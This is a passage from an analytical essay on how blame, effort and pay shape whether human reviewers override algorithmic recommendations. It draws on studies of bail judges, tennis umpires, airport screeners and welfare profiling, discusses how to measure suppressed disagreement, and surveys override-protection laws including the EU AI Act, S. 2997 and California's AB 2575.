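The same inequality suggests that better software makes reviewers harder to motivate. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, p is 0.01, and a check that costs her 0.05 is worthwhile only if a exceeds c by more than 5. At p = 0.1, the difference would only have to exceed 0.5. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reached a similar conclusion. As AI systems become more reliable, organizations may have to pay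 more to get people to oversee them effectively, even though the remaining failures can still be expensive.

### Blame that depends on the recommendation

The model above is similar to, but simpler than, one in McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their main example, a judge decides whether to release or jail a defendant before trial, and the algorithm recommends one or the other. The judge has information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks, and vice versa. Wrongly releasing and wrongly jailing a defendant both count as losses for the judge, but her loss is larger by Δ if she releases someone against the recommendation and that person then commits a crime or misses court.

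Let x be the cost of jailing someone harmless and y the cost of releasing someone who reoffends. Without the extra blame, the judge releases a defendant if she puts the risk at or below x / (x + y). When the algorithm recommends jail, this limit falls to

x / (x + y + Δ)

If x, y and Δ are all 1, the limit drops from one-half to one-third. A defendant whom the judge considers a 40% risk then goes to jail because of the recommendation, even if her estimate already accounts for everything the recommendation tells her about him. In the simpler model, this is the same as raising k from 1 to 2, which makes her decisions depend less on what she alone knows.

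According to McLaughlin and Spiess, a judge may be reluctant to override an algorithm even if the court doesn't punish her for it. She may fear an audit or a public backlash. She may also treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel a loss more keenly if she departed from it. They suggest that the algorithm should less often give the recommendation judges fear to override, and should give none when it is least certain. Without a recommendation, the judge has less information, but she can act on her own information without having to override the algorithm.

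This theory describes what would follow if reviewers were penalized for overriding the algorithm. To find out whether they are, researchers need a setting in which the recommendation changes while the information behind it stays the same.

Kentucky judges could already see a computed risk level for each defendant when a new policy took effect in June 2011. The policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone with low or moderate risk. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* gives the scale, on which 13 points counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. Two nearly identical defendants could therefore score 13 and 14, and only the first would get the lenient recommendation.

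Albright compared defendants on each side and found that decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk groups relative to the high-risk group. The recommendation caused only part of this increase, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and adjusting for the rest gave the effect of 30 to 40% for marginal cases. She also checked people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without software that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

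The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the risk levels were not new to them, so it must have done more than inform them. Albright suggests shared blame as the explanation, which would lower a in the model. If a falls from 1 to 0.6 while k stays at 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. The data would look much the same if a had stayed constant and c had risen because judges felt expected to comply.

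By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The participants had no voters or newspapers to worry about. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Blame also varies over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and they returned to their usual practice shortly afterward. A release that went wrong would have hurt the judge more before an election, which the model represents as a higher k, while the algorithm's advice was presumably no more reliable than usual. Rates of misconduct before trial barely changed, so the extra caution seems to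 have done little for public safety.

### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis has an advantage over bail as a test because researchers can know who was right. From 2006, players could challenge an umpire's call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. If the umpire was wrong, a stadium screen showed everyone the mistake.

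A wrong "in" call is simple to reverse, since the ball was out and that usually settles the point. A wrong "out" call is harder to reverse because it has stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. After Hawk-Eye was introduced, a wrong "out" call was therefore probably worse for officials than a wrong "in" call.

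*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from earlier tournaments without challenges. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball's position at those tournaments too, so the researchers could score officials' calls against the same standard in both periods.

| Officials' first calls | Change once players could challenge |
|---|---|
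| Ball up to 20 mm out, wrongly called "in" | Up 8.6 percentage points, from about 25% |
| Ball up to 20 mm in, wrongly called "out" | Down 4.1 points |
| All mistakes within 100 mm of the line | Down 1.1 points, which could be chance |
| Mistakes on serves within 20 mm of the line | Up 7.3 points |

Officials started calling more close balls "in", as the model would predict. If the penalty for either mistake is 1, an official should call a ball "in" whenever she thinks the chance that it was in is above 50%. If the penalty for a wrong "out" call rises to 1.5, that threshold falls to 40%.

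The officials also adjusted during matches. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they were more likely to call the next close balls "in", and reversals of "in" calls had the opposite effect. The shift was stronger after a wrong "out" call. Some of this could be learning, since officials can also see from a public reversal how they have been misjudging the ball.

The comparison across tournaments is less certain, because the sport did not choose at random which events got the system. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without challenges, the shift was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically clear. Unlike a claims reviewer, an umpire makes her call before the machine gives its answer. The study is therefore evidence that the consequences of being corrected change people's decisions, but it doesn't directly measure how reviewers respond to an override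 penalty.

It also shows why an average error rate can mislead. Overall accuracy near the line did not get worse, and may have improved slightly, but players on one side of a close call did worse than before. In an insurance office, a similar shift could reduce unnecessary payments and increase wrongful denials without changing the total number of mistakes.

### Experiments with pay and effort

The bail and tennis studies concern blame. Other researchers have varied effort or money directly, which is closer to the c in the model. Extra work reduced corrections in the annotation experiment, and *SimClinician* (2025) reports a similar effect. It simulated psychologists using an AI system for diagnosis, and requiring one extra click to confirm an override raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 22.9 percentage points, but a simulation is weak evidence about real psychologists.

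If effort discourages overrides, an employer might try to pay for independent judgment. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this with 180 people. Their starting point is a formula much like the one above. A person who could solve a case herself with accuracy h will accept an AI's answer if the AI's accuracy is at least

h − λ / (γ + β)

where λ is the effort of solving the case, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is worth 0.2 and the reward and penalty are each 1, someone who would be right 90% of the time will accept the answer of an AI that is right only 80% of the time. She loses accuracy, but it isn't worth her while to do better.

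The participants had five minutes to classify 30 distorted pictures, or about ten seconds each. They could accept the AI's label or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for every picture they solved correctly themselves. A third group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low.

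| Result | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which people accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on pictures where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus nearly eliminated simple acceptance of the AI's answers but made decisions slightly worse. Many people chose to solve a picture themselves, then entered the answer the AI had already given them. One participant admitted to doing this for the money even when the AI seemed right. The targeted bonus improved accuracy where human judgment was most useful, although people in that group completed fewer pictures. An employer who rewarded every override would probably have the same problem as one who penalized every override, because neither policy depends on whether the reviewer is right.

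Paying for accuracy is the obvious alternative. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In some versions, they gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

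In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those who could consult the AI did so on average for 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.5 when it was. With money at stake, their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. But people with no AI and no money at stake got 28% right and declined to answer 32% of the time.

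Money therefore made people more careful, but left them far worse off than if they had never seen the advice. The model can't explain this gap because it takes p as given, and wrong advice seems to have lowered p itself. In another of the experiments, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 when people had access to the AI. Someone who is convinced that a wrong answer is right won't override it at any threshold below 1, however small the penalty. This automation bias limits what an organization can achieve by removing penalties.

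Incentives can also make people rely on an algorithm more. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices with an algorithm's help. Participants relied on the algorithm more when their pay depended on their performance than when it was fixed. This need not conflict with the film experiments, where the advice was nearly always bad, because people who are paid to be right should follow good advice more and bad advice less.

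Penalizing agreement with an algorithm can also do harm. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog and colleagues had workers judge images and then see recommendations from an AI system that they knew was right 85% of the time. Workers used the AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Penalties for overriding and penalties for agreeing both give a worker a reason to decide differently than she would if she cared only about getting the case right.

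### Judges whose overrides made things worse

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the reviewer's estimates are accurate. The strongest evidence against that assumption comes from a study of bail judges. Angelova and colleagues found that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

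A judge might override because she is more lenient than the system's designers, which would not be a mistake about risk. To allow for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

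On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better choosing their overrides by flipping a coin. These judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The successful 10% seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

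This is a serious problem for the view that organizations should simply leave reviewers alone. These judges had broad discretion, and most of them used it badly. But they had little chance to get information beyond what the algorithm used. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A naviHealth coordinator who has followed a patient for two weeks, or a nurse standing at the bedside, may have much more information. Allegheny's screeners, who had time to examine a family's records, corrected many of the faulty scores.

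### When discouraging overrides helps

Let A be the harm to everyone concerned when a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, and K the harm when she overrides a right one. Let q be the share of her overrides that really do correct a wrong recommendation. An organization reduces harm by preventing those overrides only if

q < K / (A + K)

The dividing line is 50% when the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 20% when accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as harmful as overriding a correct one. The table applies this to the 50 overrides in the earlier example, with K = 1.

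| Overrides that correct a wrong recommendation | Effect of the 50 overrides if A = 1 | Effect if A = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Harm falls by 30 | Harm falls by 150 |
| 40% | Harm rises by 10 | Harm falls by 50 |
| 10% | Harm rises by 40 | Harm rises by 25 |

In the middle row, most of the reviewer's overrides are wrong. Their accuracy alone doesn't determine whether she should stop overriding the algorithm, because that also depends on the relative size of the harms.

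The harms differ greatly between the five settings. If a coordinator wrongly extends a nursing home stay, the insurer pays for a few unnecessary days. If she wrongly accepts the predicted date, a patient may go home unable to use the bathroom. A is then much larger than K, so even a coordinator who is often mistaken should be free to override. With a sepsis alert, K is usually much larger than A, so a hospital can reasonably make it hard to ignore the alert, but not hard to change a treatment that would itself be dangerous.

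An insurer may do this calculation differently from its patients because it pays for the extra days, while most of the harm from a premature discharge falls on someone else. If it counts only its own costs, A looks small, K looks large, and a strict target seems justified. People also disagree about A and K in child welfare, but there it is because they weigh the harms to children and families differently.

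Even when most overrides do harm, penalizing all of them is a crude remedy because it also discourages the reviewers whose overrides prevent mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers make 50 overrides each, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Nine of the reviewers are right 40% of the time, so each adds a net 10 mistakes. The tenth is right 90% of the time and prevents a net 40. Stopping all the overrides would avoid 50 mistakes, while stopping only those of the nine would avoid 90.

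A small penalty could still help if the careless reviewers were also the less confident ones, but the bail study gives little reason to expect this. The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar risk scores. Angelova and colleagues propose learning from the most skilled judges how to improve the others' predictions, and constraining the least skilled where that fails. An organization can do either only if it knows whose overrides are right.

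## How to tell real agreement from suppressed disagreement

An organization that wants to know whose overrides are right usually starts with its log of decisions. The easiest figure to take from the log is the override rate, but a low rate has two readings. The algorithm may rarely be wrong, or reviewers may have stopped objecting. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the share of right recommendations that reviewers override by mistake, the override rate is

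wc + (1 − w)f

Suppose reviewers never override a correct recommendation. A 1% override rate can then mean that the algorithm is wrong in 1% of cases and they catch every mistake, or that it is wrong in 10% of cases and they catch one mistake in ten.

### Poland: 0.58% of profiles changed

The algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three profiles had one of the lowest published override rates. Staff changed 0.58% of the profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Other researchers report this as a 99.4% acceptance rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that the figure covers only the first half-year. They think corrections probably became more common later, although the share stayed below 4%.

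To change a profile, the counselor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could then inspect. Counselors also had little time to form a view. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less, even though the questionnaire had 24 items.

The algorithm was not good enough to explain so much agreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and her coauthors found that it used unreliable data and a misapplied statistical model, and that the ministry had fitted the formula to assumptions it made in advance. In almost a third of the employment offices, nobody changed any profiles in the first half-year. If an office handled 2,000 job seekers and each profile had a 0.58% chance of being changed, the chance of no changes would be about 1 in 100,000. Since every office used the same software, local management is a more likely explanation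 than accuracy. This fits the EDPS's finding that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

The best evidence of suppressed disagreement is a 2019 survey of one employee in each of 190 offices about what they did when a profile seemed wrong to them. Only 18% said they always corrected it. Another 40% said they mostly did, and 33% said they mostly or always left it uncorrected. Because the survey counted employees rather than cases, it doesn't measure how many wrong profiles took effect.

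An override rate also leaves out disagreement that was never logged. Counselors chose the answers that the software scored, but the options for why someone had trouble finding work did not include homelessness. Some counselors picked the nearest option, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such workarounds as a way to avoid the algorithm's result without openly correcting it.

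In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the tool in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified the personal data it used. The government stopped using the tool in 2019.

### Spain: 95% of risk scores accepted

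Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The score influences how much protection she gets. Officers can overrule it, but officials said officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a *New York Times* investigation carried by The Star. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, which studies the effects of algorithms, gives the same figure.

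In Spain, workload seems to discourage officers from overriding the score more than paperwork does. Officers raised the score in only 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked, according to an extract from Eticas's audit in the AI Incident Database. If officers accepted scores only because the scores were right, their workload should not affect how often they raised them. Eticas also worried that officers might lack clear instructions on when to intervene. It cautioned that the victims and lawyers in its sample were not representative.

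Defenders of VioGén take the same 95% figure as a sign that the tool has earned officers' trust. Professor López-Ossorio told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their own judgments. Critics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* say that some officers rely on it blindly, which would be automation bias.

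The outcomes are troubling but don't settle the question. About 14% of women whom VioGén scored as low risk, and 8% of those it scored as negligible risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women assessed by the system, 55 of the victims had one of these two scores. To judge that number, we would need to know what the officers could have seen at the time and what share of all assessed women had these scores. If most did, even a useful score would leave many killings in these two groups. Police were still using VioGén in 2024.

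### Blind re-review of accepted cases

A more direct test is to look for mistakes among the recommendations that reviewers accepted. In a blind re-review, a second person judges a random sample of these cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

Suppose reviewers override 100 of 10,000 recommendations, and 90 of those overrides are right. The organization draws 400 of the 9,900 accepted cases at random, and the second reviewer finds 32 of them wrong, or 8%. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 5% and 11%. At 8%, the reviewers missed about 792 wrong recommendations, and their catch rate is

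90 / (90 + 792) ≈ 10%

Reviewers would catch about 15% of the algorithm's mistakes if 5% of the cases they accepted were wrong, and 8% if 11% were. Yet a manager who looked only at the overrides would see that 90% of them were right. That high figure could be a sign of suppressed disagreement, because reviewers who are penalized for every override tend to override only when they are nearly certain.

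The second reviewer has to check more than 400 cases to show that few mistakes were missed. Even with no mistakes found in 400, the true share could still be as high as 0.75%, which would mean 74 missed mistakes and a catch rate of only 55%.

The second reviewer also makes mistakes. Suppose she recognizes 90% of wrong decisions but also marks 5% of right ones as wrong. If t is the true share of wrong decisions, she will mark

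0.9t + 0.05(1 − t)

of the sample as wrong. When this comes to 8%, t is only about 3.5%, and the catch rate is about 20% instead of 10%. A third person who judges the disputed cases, also blind, can remove many of the false alarms. But a re-reviewer who has only the file may know less than the first reviewer, who perhaps met the applicant. Some apparent mistakes will then be good decisions with poor records, and some real ones will be invisible.

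### Seeded test cases at airports

In a seeded test case, the organization plants a wrong recommendation, so it knows the right answer. The faulty scores in Allegheny County were an accidental version of this test. Airports do it deliberately through threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of about 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. The added images also help screeners stay accurate, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Reviewers of an accurate algorithm probably have the same difficulty with its rare mistakes.

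Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether these scores reflect real performance. They analyzed almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the results with covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more of the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

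However, the scores made screeners look better than they were. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, but their average score on projected images was higher and rose to around 90% during the study. Training and experience may have improved their skills. The screeners may also have come to recognize the images, because the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

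A fair score for one person also takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. If a certain number of tests gives a reliability of r₁, then k times as many give

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

At the start of the study, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions that affect an individual, Buser and her colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images per screener at first and 728 by the end, when most screeners had similar, high scores. No screener saw 728 images in the last six months, yet some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores. A claims reviewer with 1,000 cases a month, 20 of them seeded, would need about a year and a half to reach even 357.

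Screeners sometimes recognize a test because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. In 34% of them, the screeners found visual flaws or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

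In a simulated screening task with 83 other screeners, threats that lined up badly with the objects around them were easier to find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimate that without this flaw, the share of missed threats at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Recognizable tests could do more damage in an office with an override penalty. A reviewer who notices that an applicant has no earlier correspondence may guess that the case is a test and override it, because the organization plainly wants tests overridden. She may still accept wrong recommendations about real people. Her score would show that she can find mistakes, but not that she is willing to act on them in real cases. An organization could make tests harder to recognize by adapting old cases, as long as it stops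 them before they affect anyone. It could also compare the catch rate on tests with the catch rate on real cases, as measured by blind re-review. If reviewers catch 80% of test mistakes and 10% of real ones, either the tests are too easy or reviewers treat them differently.

Seeded cases also test only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. A reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted mistake, so the organization has to count mistaken overrides too.

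### Finding out why a reviewer accepted

A low catch rate shows that reviewers let the algorithm's mistakes through, but not that anyone discouraged them from objecting. An organization can record a reviewer's view before she sees the recommendation, then ask her again in confidence afterward. If she accepted a wrong recommendation, her two answers can help show whether she agreed with it or suppressed her disagreement.

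| Her view before the recommendation | Her private view afterward | Likely reason she accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Too little time, information or skill |
| Right | Wrong | The recommendation changed her mind, as in automation bias |
| Right | Right | She suppressed her disagreement |

The social worker in the invented benefits case belongs in the bottom row. Changing one's mind, as in the middle row, can be reasonable, since an algorithm that is usually right deserves some weight.

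Recording reviewers' first views takes extra time, so an organization might do it only for a random sample of cases. Reviewers who have committed to an answer may defer to the software less than usual, and the sample would then make everyday review look better than it is. If managers can see these first views, a cautious reviewer will enter whatever she expects the software to recommend.

A confidential survey is cheaper, and the Polish one shows how much it can reveal. But people may misremember, and those who fear a penalty for overriding may also fear one for admitting that they held back. A coin can protect them. Each person tosses one in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether she accepted a recommendation last month that she thought was wrong. If s is the share of people who did so, the expected share of "yes" answers is

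0.5 + 0.5s

If 65% of 200 people say "yes", s is about 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means.

### Evidence an organization already has

Time logs can show that a review was too fast to be careful, but they can't confirm that a slower one was careful. Nobody reads a medical file in two seconds, but a file that stays open for ten minutes may belong to a reviewer who was away from the desk. The full distribution of times is more useful than an average like Cigna's 1.2 seconds. Timing should stop before the override form appears, or the time spent filling it out will make overrides look more thoughtful than acceptances.

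If management introduced an adherence target on a known date, it can test whether the target suppressed justified objections by having accepted cases from before and after that date re-reviewed blind. The share of wrong decisions among accepted cases should rise if the target suppressed good overrides, and stay about the same or fall if it stopped only careless ones. A drop in the override rate doesn't distinguish between these effects, because either could cause it. Checking whether the remaining overrides are more often right doesn't help much either, since they probably will be in both cases.

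Software updates and changes in the mix of cases can produce the same pattern, as the rule changes did in Allegheny County. An organization that introduces the target in some offices a few months before others can use the later offices as a comparison.

Appeals provide an outside check, although appealed cases are not a random sample. Appeals also reveal mistakes in only one direction, because a patient may contest a denial but nobody appeals an approval that should have been a denial. A sudden rise in successful appeals after a new target is introduced is a reason to investigate, if the appeals process has not changed.

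### When the measure becomes a target

All of these measures become less trustworthy once someone's pay or standing depends on them, because reviewers or managers can then raise their scores without reviewing cases any better.

| Measure with a target | How to meet the target without better review |
|---|---|
| Override rate above a minimum | Override cases in which nobody will object |
| Few mistakes in blind re-review | Choose easy cases for the sample, or let the second reviewer learn the first decision |
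| Catch rate on seeded cases | Learn what the tests look like, or plant easier ones |
| Agreement between first view and final decision | Guess the recommendation and enter it as the first view |
| Minimum time per case | Leave the file open |
| Favorable survey answers | Press staff to answer well, or survey only those who stay |
| Few successful appeals | Make appeals harder, or settle strong ones before a ruling |

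A quota for overrides can create more mistakes than it corrects, though it is the most tempting of these targets because it looks like a direct cure for routine agreement. Suppose the organization in the example requires reviewers to override 5% of recommendations, or 500 instead of 100. If they choose the extra 400 at random from the accepted cases, about 32 will correct a mistake and 368 will create one. The catch rate rises from 10% to 14%, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 802 to 1,138. Reviewers who chose the extra cases carefully would do better, but the quota would not give more time to those who were already too rushed to find mistakes.

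A regulator could accidentally create an override quota. An employer who knows that the ICO is wary of routine agreement may ask staff for a few more overrides before an inspection. Those extra overrides would be less likely to satisfy an inspector who asked for a blind re-review of accepted cases.

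## Laws and bills on punishing overrides

Many laws require a person to make or check an automated decision, but few protect that person from being punished for overriding it. California's health insurance law, the Medicare Advantage rules and the EU's data protection and AI laws do little to regulate reviewers' incentives. A US Senate bill from October 2025 would forbid health care employers from punishing overrides. California's legislature passed a narrower ban in August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30.

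### Laws that require a human decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. An algorithm may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so an insurer probably could not comply by having a doctor sign dozens of denials within seconds. But the law sets no minimum time per case and does not restrict how insurers score their reviewers.

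Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that insurers may use a length of stay predicted by software like nH Predict as an aid, but can't end nursing home coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient. A coordinator could follow these rules exactly and still be held to a 1% target, because the rules govern what evidence she and the physician consider but don't address whether her employer can penalize her for approving another week.

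Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Under European regulators' guidance, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, if an employer discourages overrides, its nominally human decisions might count as automated. The people affected by those decisions could then object, but Article 22 does not protect an employee whose manager disciplines her for an override.

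The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the reviewer's position. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions discipline, targets or caseloads, though a court might decide that a reviewer who could lose her job for an override lacks authority or support. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations, so an employee who reports a ban on overrides may be safer than one who ignores it.

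Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. A deal that EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as public benefits, hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

### The Right to Override Act

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) on October 9, 2025. The bill would prohibit health care employers from punishing a professional for an override that she judged appropriate for the patient, provided she was acting within her scope of practice (the work her license allows). She would not have to show that the override turned out to be right.

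The bill defines "adverse employment action" very broadly. The term includes dismissal and demotion, but also a heavier work schedule, a missed raise, a retaliatory investigation, a lost training opportunity and a bad performance review. A final clause adds any other action or inaction that leaves the professional materially worse off. This breadth is useful because a rule against firing alone would not stop most of the documented pressure.

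The protection extends to people who make coverage decisions for a health plan, so it would include naviHealth's coordinators and Cigna's medical directors. The software also has to fit the bill's definition. nH Predict probably does, because it derives its estimates from data on past patients. Whether PxDx fits is less clear. The definition includes simple tools based on clinical practice guidelines, so showing that PxDx involves no machine learning wouldn't be enough to exclude it. Cigna could still argue that a list of acceptable billing codes is not a clinical guideline.

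For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from a federal law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under that law, an employee has to show only that her protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without that act. If Amber Lynch, the former naviHealth coordinator, showed that her overrides contributed to her dismissal, naviHealth would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway, for instance over her late paperwork.

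Employers would also need a policy that prohibits sharing "override data" about an identifiable professional. The term covers any data on whether people followed the software's output, including audit logs. The ban would extend to a small group, such as the only two nurses on a night shift, if someone could reasonably work out who was in it. An employer could still share the data when informing a patient about a decision in her care, or in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a violation of law. A breach-of-contract suit such as *Lokken* does not clearly fit the exception for legal proceedings. The bill expressly lets employers review how well the software performs.

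Each employer that uses such software would need a committee to advise on its override policy. Managers could make up no more than half of the committee, and any union that represents the staff would have a seat. The committee would meet at least four times a year, and management would have to review its suggestions but could reject them. Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override the software, and accept feedback about outputs that staff often need to override.

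The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation of the employment protections and up to $769,870 for each repeat violation. The lower figure is roughly what traditional Medicare paid for five average nursing home stays in 2022. One fine would therefore mean little to a large insurer, though fines for many employees could add up. An employee could also sue for back pay or up to triple damages, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each unlawful punishment, even if her contract had an arbitration clause. The court could reinstate her while the case was pending.

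The Senate referred the bill to its health committee on the day it was introduced, and it has not become law. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### California's AB 2575

Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation sponsored it. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she described a "double bind" in which health care workers get blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. Carmen Comsti, the nurses' association's head of government relations, added that nurses have a duty to speak up when they think something would harm a patient.

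The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on her overriding the software's output or relying on it. It covered only workers providing direct patient care, not insurers' reviewers.

Ortega's original bill also barred employers from using technology to replace or limit a worker's professional judgment. Industry groups objected that tumor-detection software had already replaced part of radiologists' judgment, to great benefit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, Ortega agreed to drop that clause and to protect workers only from punishment based "solely" on an override or on reliance. An employer with a second reason for punishing someone, such as late paperwork, would then have had a good defense. The final text also omits an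 earlier requirement that hospitals explain to staff each tool's purpose, inputs and known risks.

Workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written procedures. The bill excluded from these duties any policy requiring workers to "accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" the software's output, so a hospital could not defeat the bill by writing a procedure that told nurses to obey the software.

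A sepsis protocol would have tested how far this clause went. Requiring nurses to draw blood after every alert looks like compulsory deference, but requiring them to get a doctor's approval before skipping the blood draw could pass for an ordinary written procedure. Yet Melissa Beebe said that such an approval requirement kept her from overriding an alert at UC Davis.

The bill also dealt with lawsuits by injured patients. A company that developed, selected or deployed the software could not have argued that a worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that frees the company from liability. It could still have argued that the worker shared the blame. If a jury had found a nurse 30% at fault, the company might have paid less, but it could not have used her mistake to avoid paying altogether. This would have partly protected nurses from becoming what Elish calls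 a moral crumple zone.

Together, the two bills would have reached most of the pressures on reviewers in health care, but not all of them.

| Pressure | S. 2997 | AB 2575 |
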